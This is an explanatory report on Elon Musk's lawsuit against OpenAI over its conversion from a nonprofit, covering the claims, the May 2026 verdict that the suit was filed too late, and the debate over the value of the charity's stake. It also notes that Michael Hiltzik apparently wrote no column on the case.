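# Michael Hiltzik on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its for-profit conversion

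## What did Musk sue OpenAI over, and how did the case end?

Michael Hiltzik is a business columnist at the Los Angeles Times, where he writes about companies, technology and public policy. He and his colleague Chuck Philips won the 1999 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting with articles on corruption in the entertainment industry. He is sceptical of what the artificial intelligence industry says its products can do and of what investors expect them to earn.

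*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit over whether the people who run OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and helped found OpenAI in 2015, brought the case against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, and later against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer. He lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late.

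### How OpenAI changed form

OpenAI began on 8 December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. Musk's first *Complaint* (2024) quotes at length from its certificate of incorporation, which committed it to developing AI technology for the public benefit. Under the certificate, the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. Lawyers call such property charitable assets, which are money, goods and rights that a charity may use only for its stated purpose.

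In March 2019 the nonprofit announced a capped-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI warned prospective investors that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a much larger change, in which the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would give up control of it. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In May 2025, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2026) recounted in a court filing that the revised conversion closed on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved it. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI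 Foundation, ended up with a minority stake in the company and governance rights over it.

### The first suit and the missing contract

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024 in San Francisco Superior Court, ten months before OpenAI published its plan to end nonprofit control. He made five claims: breach of contract, promissory estoppel, breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition under California's business code, and a claim for an accounting. Promissory estoppel allows a court to enforce a promise without a contract if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Fiduciary duty is the duty of loyalty people owe when they handle others' money or affairs. An accounting would have forced OpenAI to show where Musk's money went.

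The contract claim depended on what Musk called the "Founding Agreement". He said that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed in 2015 that the new laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with something like a human's range of abilities) for the benefit of humanity. He said they had also agreed to release its technology as open source, except where safety required withholding it.

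Musk never produced a signed contract containing those terms, so he pieced the agreement together from other documents. In June 2015 Altman emailed him a plan under which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all". The certificate of incorporation followed in December, and a public announcement three days later described the research as free from financial obligations.

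Before it can enforce a contract, a court has to establish who promised what to whom, and much of that is unclear from these papers. Altman's email proposed starting a laboratory. The passages Musk quoted contain no promise never to add a commercial arm, and a month earlier Altman had already suggested "startup-like compensation" for the staff. The certificate is a filing with the state of Delaware, not a promise to a particular donor, and it committed the corporation only to "seek" to release technology as open source "when applicable". Three founders may well have shared an understanding in 2015 and still have left nothing definite enough to sue on. The certificate was better evidence for another theory, that OpenAI held its property for a charitable purpose and had misused it, and the case moved toward that theory over the next two years.

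Musk dated the breach to 2023. That March OpenAI released GPT-4 and kept its design secret. In November the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. Musk alleged that OpenAI had by then become a Microsoft subsidiary in practice. He also argued that GPT-4 already amounted to AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. He asked the court to hold OpenAI to the Founding Agreement.

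No court ruled on any of this. Musk voluntarily withdrew the suit and filed a new one in federal court, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

### From 26 claims to two

The second suit, filed on 5 August 2024 in the Northern District of California, was much broader and angrier in tone. In the federal *Complaint*, Musk (2024) called the affair a "tale of altruism versus greed" and listed fifteen claims. The first was now promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it. Others included civil racketeering and false advertising, while breach of contract had dropped to sixth. In a motion that Fortune (2024) reported that October, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the "carcass" of the Founding Agreement was "larded with allegations of fraud, racketeering, and false advertising". The magazine pointed out that Musk would have to show that OpenAI had meant to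 defraud him from the outset, and that he had no clear evidence of it.

Musk expanded the suit to 26 claims by amending his complaint. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed three derivative claims, in which he sought to recover money on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he had no legal right (standing) to bring them. She also denied his November 2024 request for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the for-profit conversion during the case. By OpenAI's count, four claims against it remained on 10 April 2026: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. (Constructive fraud covers misleading conduct by someone in a position of trust, and does not require proof of intent to deceive.) Microsoft faced one claim, of aiding and abetting the breach of trust. Later that month the judge dismissed both fraud claims at Musk's request, which AI Law Wiki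 says he made to streamline the case.

Two claims against OpenAI and its executives, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, therefore went to trial. Breach of charitable trust is the claim that someone used assets given for a charitable purpose for something else. It was not among the fifteen claims of August 2024, but the *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) listed it as the eighteenth claim. Unjust enrichment is the claim that someone kept a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. Neither claim required Musk to produce a signed contract or prove that Altman was already lying in 2015, so they were probably the most plausible part of his case.

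### What Musk asked for

Musk changed his demands three weeks before the trial. In January 2026 he had told the court that he wanted disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains, and that the money should go to him. His damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, calculated the OpenAI nonprofit's gains by multiplying the current value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions. Under this theory Musk, who said he was defending the charity, would have collected a very large sum from it. Wazzan confirmed this at his deposition, saying that part of the nonprofit's economic interest "would transfer to Musk".

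On 7 April Musk gave that up. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, told the court that he would seek nothing for himself and named five orders he wanted instead:

- a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and open research
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the business
- the surrender to the charity of the two men's equity and other personal gains
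- the return to the charity of all other improper gains, including Microsoft's
- the unwinding of the for-profit conversion, which he called the most fundamental of the five

OpenAI called this a "legal ambush", objecting that both sides had spent months preparing to argue about a payment to Musk. It also objected that recovering money for the nonprofit is what a derivative claim does, and the judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring one. California law lets a director, enough members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director, and Musk was none of these. He had also not tried to stop the October 2025 transaction, and his own expert on nonprofits had testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings. Musk relied on a different provision of the California code, which lets a plaintiff with standing sue to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to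 otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. Because of how the trial ended, the judge never had to choose between these positions.

Press reports of the sum at stake varied. Roytburg (2026), writing in Fortune on the trial's first day, put it at more than $130 billion, while Goldman (2026) gave $150 billion in the title of *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The only figure with a known derivation comes from the expert, Wazzan, who traced up to $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Those donations totaled $38 million by the count used at trial (Musk had claimed more than $44 million in 2024), so Wazzan attributed up to about $3,500 of OpenAI's present value to each dollar donated.

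### The trial and the verdict

The court in Oakland chose a jury on 27 April 2026 and heard opening statements the next day. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jurors that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, "stole a charity" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the business, but Molo said it was as if a museum's gift shop had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about a diary from OpenAI's early years, and the jury learned that Brockman's stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

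The defendants denied that anyone had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when his co-founders refused, and tried to fold it into Tesla before he left. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had his own competitor, xAI. The Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion.

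Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial into a liability phase, heard by the jury, and a remedies phase, which she alone would decide. The nine jurors were advisory, so she could adopt or reject their finding. They began deliberating on the morning of Monday 18 May while she went ahead with the remedies phase. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted with news of a verdict, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jurors had deliberated for less than two hours and answered only the first question on the form. They found unanimously that the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had run out on Musk's case.

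Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, so that claim was too late if he knew before 5 August 2021 of the conduct he was complaining about. The jury found that he did, as Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*. The American Bazaar gave the cut-off dates for other counts as 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The jury found every claim out of time, including the one against Microsoft.

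Whether Musk had sued in time depended on which event counted as the wrong. OpenAI pointed to 2019, when it publicly set up its for-profit arm. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profit. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to throw the case out on this ground before trial because she considered it a factual dispute for a jury.

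Musk's complaint of February 2024 supports both sides of that dispute. In it, he says he learned of the for-profit arm when OpenAI announced it in March 2019, asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it, and then gave the nonprofit another $3.48 million that year. He also describes the exclusive licence OpenAI gave Microsoft in September 2020. If a charity betrays its donors by opening a commercial arm, then Musk had known the essentials for years. But he also pleaded that OpenAI had at first set the arm up to pay for the charitable mission. On that view, the 2019 structure was acceptable and the wrong was what OpenAI later did with it, which would have brought the claim within the deadline. The argument was reasonable, but the jury did not accept it after hearing three weeks of evidence.

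Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding and dismissed the claims "as untimely". She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The verdict did not resolve Musk's main accusation. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, whether the two men broke such a trust when they restructured OpenAI, or whether they enriched themselves unjustly. The question of unwinding the conversion never arose. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one" and that Musk had held his claims back to use as a weapon against a competitor. That goes further than the jury did. The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. Those questions covered when Musk knew something,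 but not why he waited. Molo was more accurate when he said that there had been "no finding on breach of charitable trust", though he had just lost the case and his belief that he would have won on that claim is only his opinion.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult. When Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by real evidence. Even if he won the appeal, he might get only a new trial. Reports from May 2026 show that he intended to appeal, but whether he has filed, and how far any appeal had progressed by December 2026, is unconfirmed.

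## What has Hiltzik written about the dispute, and how does he read each side's motives?

Searches found no column by Hiltzik on Musk's suits or OpenAI's conversion, so his view of either side's motives is unknown. His other work shows only a general skepticism about the promotion of new technology. In a January 2026 column, *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, he wrote about Rodney Brooks, a robot designer who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Since 2018 Brooks has published dated predictions about new technologies and checked them every year. Hiltzik shares his view that promoters exaggerate, and calls believing them "a mug's game".

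Much of the column concerns Waymo, which advertises its robotaxis as fully autonomous. Hiltzik writes that a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 stranded many of them, and that the company then acknowledged that its cars sometimes request a "confirmation check" from humans. He also includes Waymo's reply that the onboard technology always controls the car. Brooks thinks companies defend claims like this one by quietly changing what the words mean.

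In writing about Brooks's predictions, Hiltzik names neither Musk nor OpenAI. Musk's companies promote self-driving cars, humanoid robots and the settlement of Mars, all of which Brooks expects to take longer than their promoters say, and OpenAI sells the kind of chatbot that Brooks says produces "confabulations". But doubting that a product will work doesn't imply any opinion on whether its makers stole from a charity. Hiltzik also approvingly repeats Brooks's advice to build specialised language models instead of training general ones on ever more data. General-purpose models have improved so much since then that the advice already looks dated.

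### Musk's motives

Musk told the jury on 28 April 2026 that he was suing because turning a charity into a business was wrong and set a worrying precedent for other philanthropy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’* (2026). OpenAI answered that he had wanted the company for himself. Ingram's *Elon Musk makes a good point* quotes OpenAI's account of the founders' 2017 talks, in which Musk "wanted majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO".

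If that account is right, Musk must have been discussing a for-profit OpenAI about two years before the capped-profit subsidiary existed, because nobody can own equity in a charity. Musk replied that he had never objected to a small for-profit subsidiary, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", as Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* reported from CNBC's coverage. That fits his argument at trial that the wrong came later, but fits less well with a demand for most of the shares.

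Musk also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, points out that Musk founded xAI, a for-profit competitor, in 2023, the year before he first sued. Three weeks before the trial, he gave up his claim to the money, the most obvious way he could profit from winning, but he was still asking the court to remove a rival's leaders and undo its corporate structure. He complained on the stand that he had provided "$38 million of essentially free funding" for an $800 billion company. That complaint could have come from a betrayed donor or from an investor who had missed out, and he may well have felt like both.

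### Altman's and Brockman's motives

Altman testified on 12 May. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that, when asked about the charge that he had stolen a charity, he said it was difficult "to even wrap my head around that framing" and argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised the money OpenAI needed. Local News Matters (2026) described him fending off repeated accusations of dishonesty under cross-examination.

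The need for capital is a good explanation for taking on investors, but it does not explain why Brockman's own stake grew to $30 billion. Still, the size of his stake in 2026 is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2019, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would make money.

The verdict did not depend on either side's motives. Whether Musk was a jealous competitor or a sincere donor does not determine whether his claim was sound or filed on time.

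### Other commentators

Several writers separated Musk's motives from his argument. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, conceded in March 2024 that the suit might be "an epic troll" but welcomed the attention it brought to the industry's "humanitarian posturing" (reprinted by Gulf News as *Why Musk is right about OpenAI’s hypocrisy*). Ingram thought Musk had a point about OpenAI abandoning its openness, even if "naked self-interest" drove him, because the early promises had probably helped to raise money. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected the lawyers to argue over the paperwork, but he thought the real issue was whether OpenAI still served humanity, a goal he believed had "taken a back seat to money". Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI, dismissed the feud itself in a Guardian column four days before the verdict (listed by the aggregator QOSHE as *The Elon Musk v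 Sam Altman battle is a distraction*, 2026). Hiltzik's distrust of technology promoters is compatible with any of these positions.

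## What was the charity owed, and what does Hiltzik say about it?

Hiltzik's views on what the charity was owed and on either side's motives are unknown. The ten or so columns on his Los Angeles Times author page around April 2025, when campaigners were pressing California to intervene, covered subjects such as tariffs, vaccines, Social Security and P.G. Wodehouse. That list is too short to show that he never wrote about the conversion. Lawyers, advocacy groups and other writers disagreed by hundreds of billions of dollars over what the charity should have received.

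### Why a charity's property stays charitable

A charity may sell nearly anything it owns, including a whole business, as long as the value stays in charitable use. Under California law, a charitable corporation holds its property in trust for the purposes in its founding documents, and OpenAI's certificate made that dedication irrevocable. Suppose a charity sells a hospital for its full value of $80 million. The buyer may run the hospital for profit, because the charity now has the $80 million and must spend it on health care. If the buyer pays only $50 million, $30 million of charitable value has gone to the buyer, and directors who knowingly agreed to that price have failed in their duty.

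The advocacy group Public Citizen applied this rule to OpenAI in its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, arguing that if the business became for-profit, the charity's assets must be "disgorged and devoted to" charitable use. But those assets were hard to identify, and cash was a small part of them. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (2023) reported from tax filings that the nonprofit had tens of millions of dollars and kept control of all of that money when the commercial arm began in 2019. That answers the accusation that donors' money paid for the new business. The charity's most valuable assets were its power to run that business and its right to the profits left over once investors had reached their caps, neither of which had a market price.

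Some opponents thought the charity should not sell control at any price. In April 2025, a coalition of former OpenAI employees, academics and others sent the attorneys general Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which based its argument on the wording of OpenAI's legal purpose. That purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and building AGI is at most a means to it. A charity that controls a leading developer can hold it to that purpose, whereas a foundation with a large endowment can only make grants. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, similarly told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the nonprofit would lose its "inside track" on the work, and that money could hardly make up for losing such a rare position.

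### Who can go to court

The public is the beneficiary of a charity like OpenAI, but no member of the public has a large enough personal stake to sue on everyone's behalf, so states give that job to their attorneys general. OpenAI had to satisfy two of them: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters. They are the two people in the title of Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*.

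Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that when somebody asks whether a donor can sue because a charity has changed course, "as a general rule, the answer to that is no". A completed gift no longer belongs to the donor. If donors kept a general right to supervise their gifts, a charity with thousands of donors could face thousands of lawsuits, each based on a different idea of its mission.

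A donor who attached enforceable conditions to a gift may still be able to sue over them, and California's attorney general can authorise a private person to bring a case in the state's name. Musk argued that his donations came with conditions and so created a charitable trust. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze the conversion in March 2025, she considered it a close question whether he was right. The verdict was about timing and did not settle that question.

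In *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, an interview about the March ruling, Chan Loui suggested that if an attorney general failed to act for political reasons, the judge could instead appoint a "special interest party" to represent the public, though Gonzalez Rogers never appointed one.

Everyone else could only petition Bonta, who was already investigating by January 2025. That month he asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* reports that dozens of California nonprofits wrote to him the same month, asking him to examine how OpenAI would value the assets and to make sure that the charity would be truly independent. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises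 to Serve Public Good* describes a later letter in which more than 50 labor and nonprofit organisations told him that OpenAI had "failed to protect its charitable assets".

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni (2026), in *Don't let the OpenAI soap opera hide the precedent*, objects that the two officials then settled the matter without a judge's review. He fears that other technology charities will now move their assets into private companies in exchange for some shares. He also blames the lack of review for Musk's lawsuit, which cannot be right, since Musk first sued twenty months before the deal closed. His main complaint is stronger, because two elected officials negotiated over one of the country's largest pools of charitable wealth and no court has tested whether they got enough for it.

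### The Blue Cross precedent

California had faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint in 1993 and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. The nonprofit still owned the rest, so Blue Cross said it had not converted and had no new obligation to charity. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the state department that then regulated health plans pushed for a settlement. In 1996 Blue Cross completed its conversion and put more than $3 billion, much of it in WellPoint stock, into two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

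OpenAI's history looks much the same up to this point. Each charity first put a commercial subsidiary under its own control and faced the question of full conversion years later. Neither business had the cash to buy itself from its charity, so both paid largely in shares. In both cases, outside groups with no right to sue got regulators interested.

But the two Blue Cross foundations were independent of the insurer, and they sold their WellPoint shares over time to pay for grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) contrasted those foundations with the OpenAI Foundation, which is still closely tied to OpenAI. Nonprofit leaders told the magazine that they worried about the OpenAI Foundation's independence and accountability.

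The price was also easier to check in 1996, because WellPoint traded on the stock exchange, while OpenAI's value came from private funding rounds. And money could serve Blue Cross's purpose, since a foundation can pay for clinics or research whether or not it owns an insurer. If the open letter was right about OpenAI's purpose, no sum of money could serve it. The precedent is therefore good evidence that California can make a converting charity pay billions, but it is little help in valuing control over a company that might build AGI.

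### From $37.5 billion to $130 billion

Reports in late 2024 put the nonprofit's prospective share at about $37.5 billion, or a quarter of a company then valued at $150 billion. The plan OpenAI published that December offered the charity tens of billions of dollars for giving up control, and the company boasted that the result would be "the world's best-equipped nonprofit", as Understanding AI reported.

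In *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a made-up example to explain how a company could buy itself with its own shares. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under awkward nonprofit governance and would be worth $100 billion without it. A shell company with no assets offers the charity 40% of its shares in exchange for OpenAI. Once the deal closes, those shares are worth $40 billion, so the charity has gained $10 billion and nobody has needed any cash.

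Such a deal can still be unfair. In the same example, the charity's consent creates $70 billion of new value, but the charity gets $10 billion of it and the shell company's owners get $60 billion, though they put in nothing. Real investors and employees contribute money and work, so they deserve some of the gain. How much is a matter for bargaining, and in OpenAI's case Altman both ran the business and sat on the charity's board.

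Musk disrupted that bargaining on 10 February 2025, when he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, about two and a half times the reported $37.5 billion. If an outsider would pay that much, Bonta and Jennings could ask why the charity should accept less from the company it controlled. The board unanimously rejected the bid four days later. Musk had told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI kept its charitable mission and stopped offering its assets for sale, so he may have wanted to make the conversion more expensive at least as much as he wanted the assets.

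The two figures aren't directly comparable because Musk was bidding for control, which usually costs more than a minority stake. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had already argued in The Markup's report that OpenAI owed the nonprofit a premium for this reason. A charity's directors may also turn down the highest bidder if they think he would damage its mission, and Musk owned a competing laboratory. His offer was useful evidence that $37.5 billion was too low if the charity lost control, but much weaker evidence of how large a stake would be fair if the charity kept control.

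By September 2025, OpenAI was proposing to leave the nonprofit in control after all and give it a stake worth more than $100 billion. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged both officials to reject the proposal. The group argued that OpenAI had clearly operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, the month Altman was dismissed and returned. On that view, the nonprofit's control was already a formality, and a bigger stake would not make it real again.

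The charity's final stake, in October, was about 26% of a company valued at $500 billion, or $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The dollar value of the charity's stake had more than tripled within a year, but its percentage had hardly changed from the one-quarter stake reported in 2024. Nearly all the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation.

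### What happened to the profits above the caps

Under the old caps, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Bethany McLean, a host of the podcast Capitalisn't, gave this example in the episode *Profit or Purpose?*, which Chicago Booth published. Whatever remained after investors reached their caps went to the charity. The conversion replaced these capped claims with ordinary shares, which have no cap.

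Whether the charity lost money by this depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors' capped claims come to $500 billion and that they collect all of it before the charity receives anything:

| Total eventually paid out | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
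| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |

In this example, the shares are the better deal for the charity if OpenAI pays out less than about $676 billion, and the caps are far better if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders hoped for. OpenAI partly covered the second case by giving the charity a warrant, which entitles it to more shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

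Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that most of OpenAI's future profits had belonged to the nonprofit before the conversion. He put the loss at more than $250 billion, even assuming the charity's new powers were as good as its old ones. He based this estimate on the price investors were already paying for OpenAI and on his interpretation of the order in which profits would be paid out. There was no market price to check it against, because the charity's right to the remaining profits had never been for sale. But he was right to compare the charity's new stake with what it already had. OpenAI's supporters called the $130 billion stake a huge endowment, which doesn't show whether it matched what the charity gave up.

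### What California and Delaware accepted

Bonta and Jennings dropped their objections in return for commitments about who would run the new company and how:

- The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company has the same mission as the foundation.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only that mission and must leave shareholders' returns out of account.
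- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the company from releasing a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI will stay in California and give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

Five months earlier, in a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) had denied any breach of charitable trust and called the charitable mission its "North Star". It described each structural change as a way to pursue that mission against competitors "focused on private gain", and it spent much of the letter attacking Musk. It also acknowledged that nonprofit oversight had discouraged investors.

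The need for capital is a serious argument. A charity that controls a laboratory too poor to compete has little influence over AGI, and 26% of a successful company may do more good than all the leftover profits of a failed one. But the admission about investors also supports the other side. If investors would pay more for shares without caps or strong nonprofit oversight, then the charity's rights were worth money, and OpenAI owed the charity something for each right the charity gave up.

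Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped to organise the open letter, thought that the attorneys general had won real concessions. The December 2024 plan supports his view, because it would have made the charity a wealthy shareholder with no power to choose directors or stop a release. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, had told Obsolete that the fundamental question was "whether the nonprofit will maintain legal control", and in October the nonprofit kept that control. Mowshowitz saw a loss because he compared the outcome with the 2019 structure. Legally, that structure is the better baseline, since the charity actually held its rights under it and the December plan was only a proposal.

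The foundation's legal control matters little unless its directors are willing to use it. Advocates and nonprofit experts told CalMatters, in an article that San Jose Inside published as *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, that the foundation was only nominally in charge and that the company could end up making the decisions. When the deal closed, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. To use the foundation's control, those directors would have to overrule a board they sit on. If they never do, the charity has in practice given up control without receiving the premium that Weissman said it was owed.

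The overlap was a choice, since a separate board could have held the same powers. But separate directors would not have removed the foundation's financial interest in the company. Almost all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, and its stake of roughly one quarter was worth more than $200 billion at the $852 billion valuation during the trial. If the safety committee blocks an important model and the share price falls by a tenth, the foundation loses over $20 billion that it could have spent on grants for health and AI resilience. The Blue Cross foundations reduced that kind of dependence by selling their shares. The OpenAI Foundation could also sell some of its shares, but it would give up part of the future profits that its critics already think it sold too cheaply.
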